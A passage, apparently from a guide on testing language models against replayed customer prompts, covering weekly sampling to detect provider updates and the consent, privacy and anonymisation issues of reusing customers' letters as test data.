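To catch the provider's unannounced updates, the company can rerun a fresh random sample of its prompts every week. If none of 300 sampled prompts newly fails, the company can be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of the prompts on the list newly fail. The weekly sample would catch a serious decline but could easily miss a few new faults, so it doesn't replace the full check after a known update.

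### Consent and privacy

The customers who wrote the 10,000 letters wanted answers, so running a model on the letters to answer them is close to what they asked for, at least if the test system protects the letters as well as the live system does. Keeping the letters to test next year's model is a different use, and the firm should make sure it has permission for it.

OpenAI limited its replays to users who allow this kind of use, automatically removed account-linked identifiers and identifiable information beforehand, and published only aggregate results. These precautions are sensible, but they can affect the measurement.

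Suppose the model tends to confuse a customer's old and new addresses. If the firm replaces both with the word "address", the test can't reveal this fault. Invented addresses would keep the fault detectable, as long as the firm replaces each real address with its own invented one throughout. If the model will process only these letters in deployment, the firm can avoid the problem by testing the original text inside its own protected system.

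Asking for consent can also make a list less representative, because people with sensitive problems may be more likely to refuse. Williams and colleagues point out that privacy updates can change which conversations are available for replay. The measured rate could therefore change after a company rewrites its consent form, even if the model and its users behave as before.

A customer may also withdraw consent after the firm has frozen the list. The firm should then delete that customer's letter and every stored answer to it, record that the list now has 9,999 letters, and compare the old and new models only on those. The plan should allow for such deletions, so that one withdrawal doesn't void the whole result.
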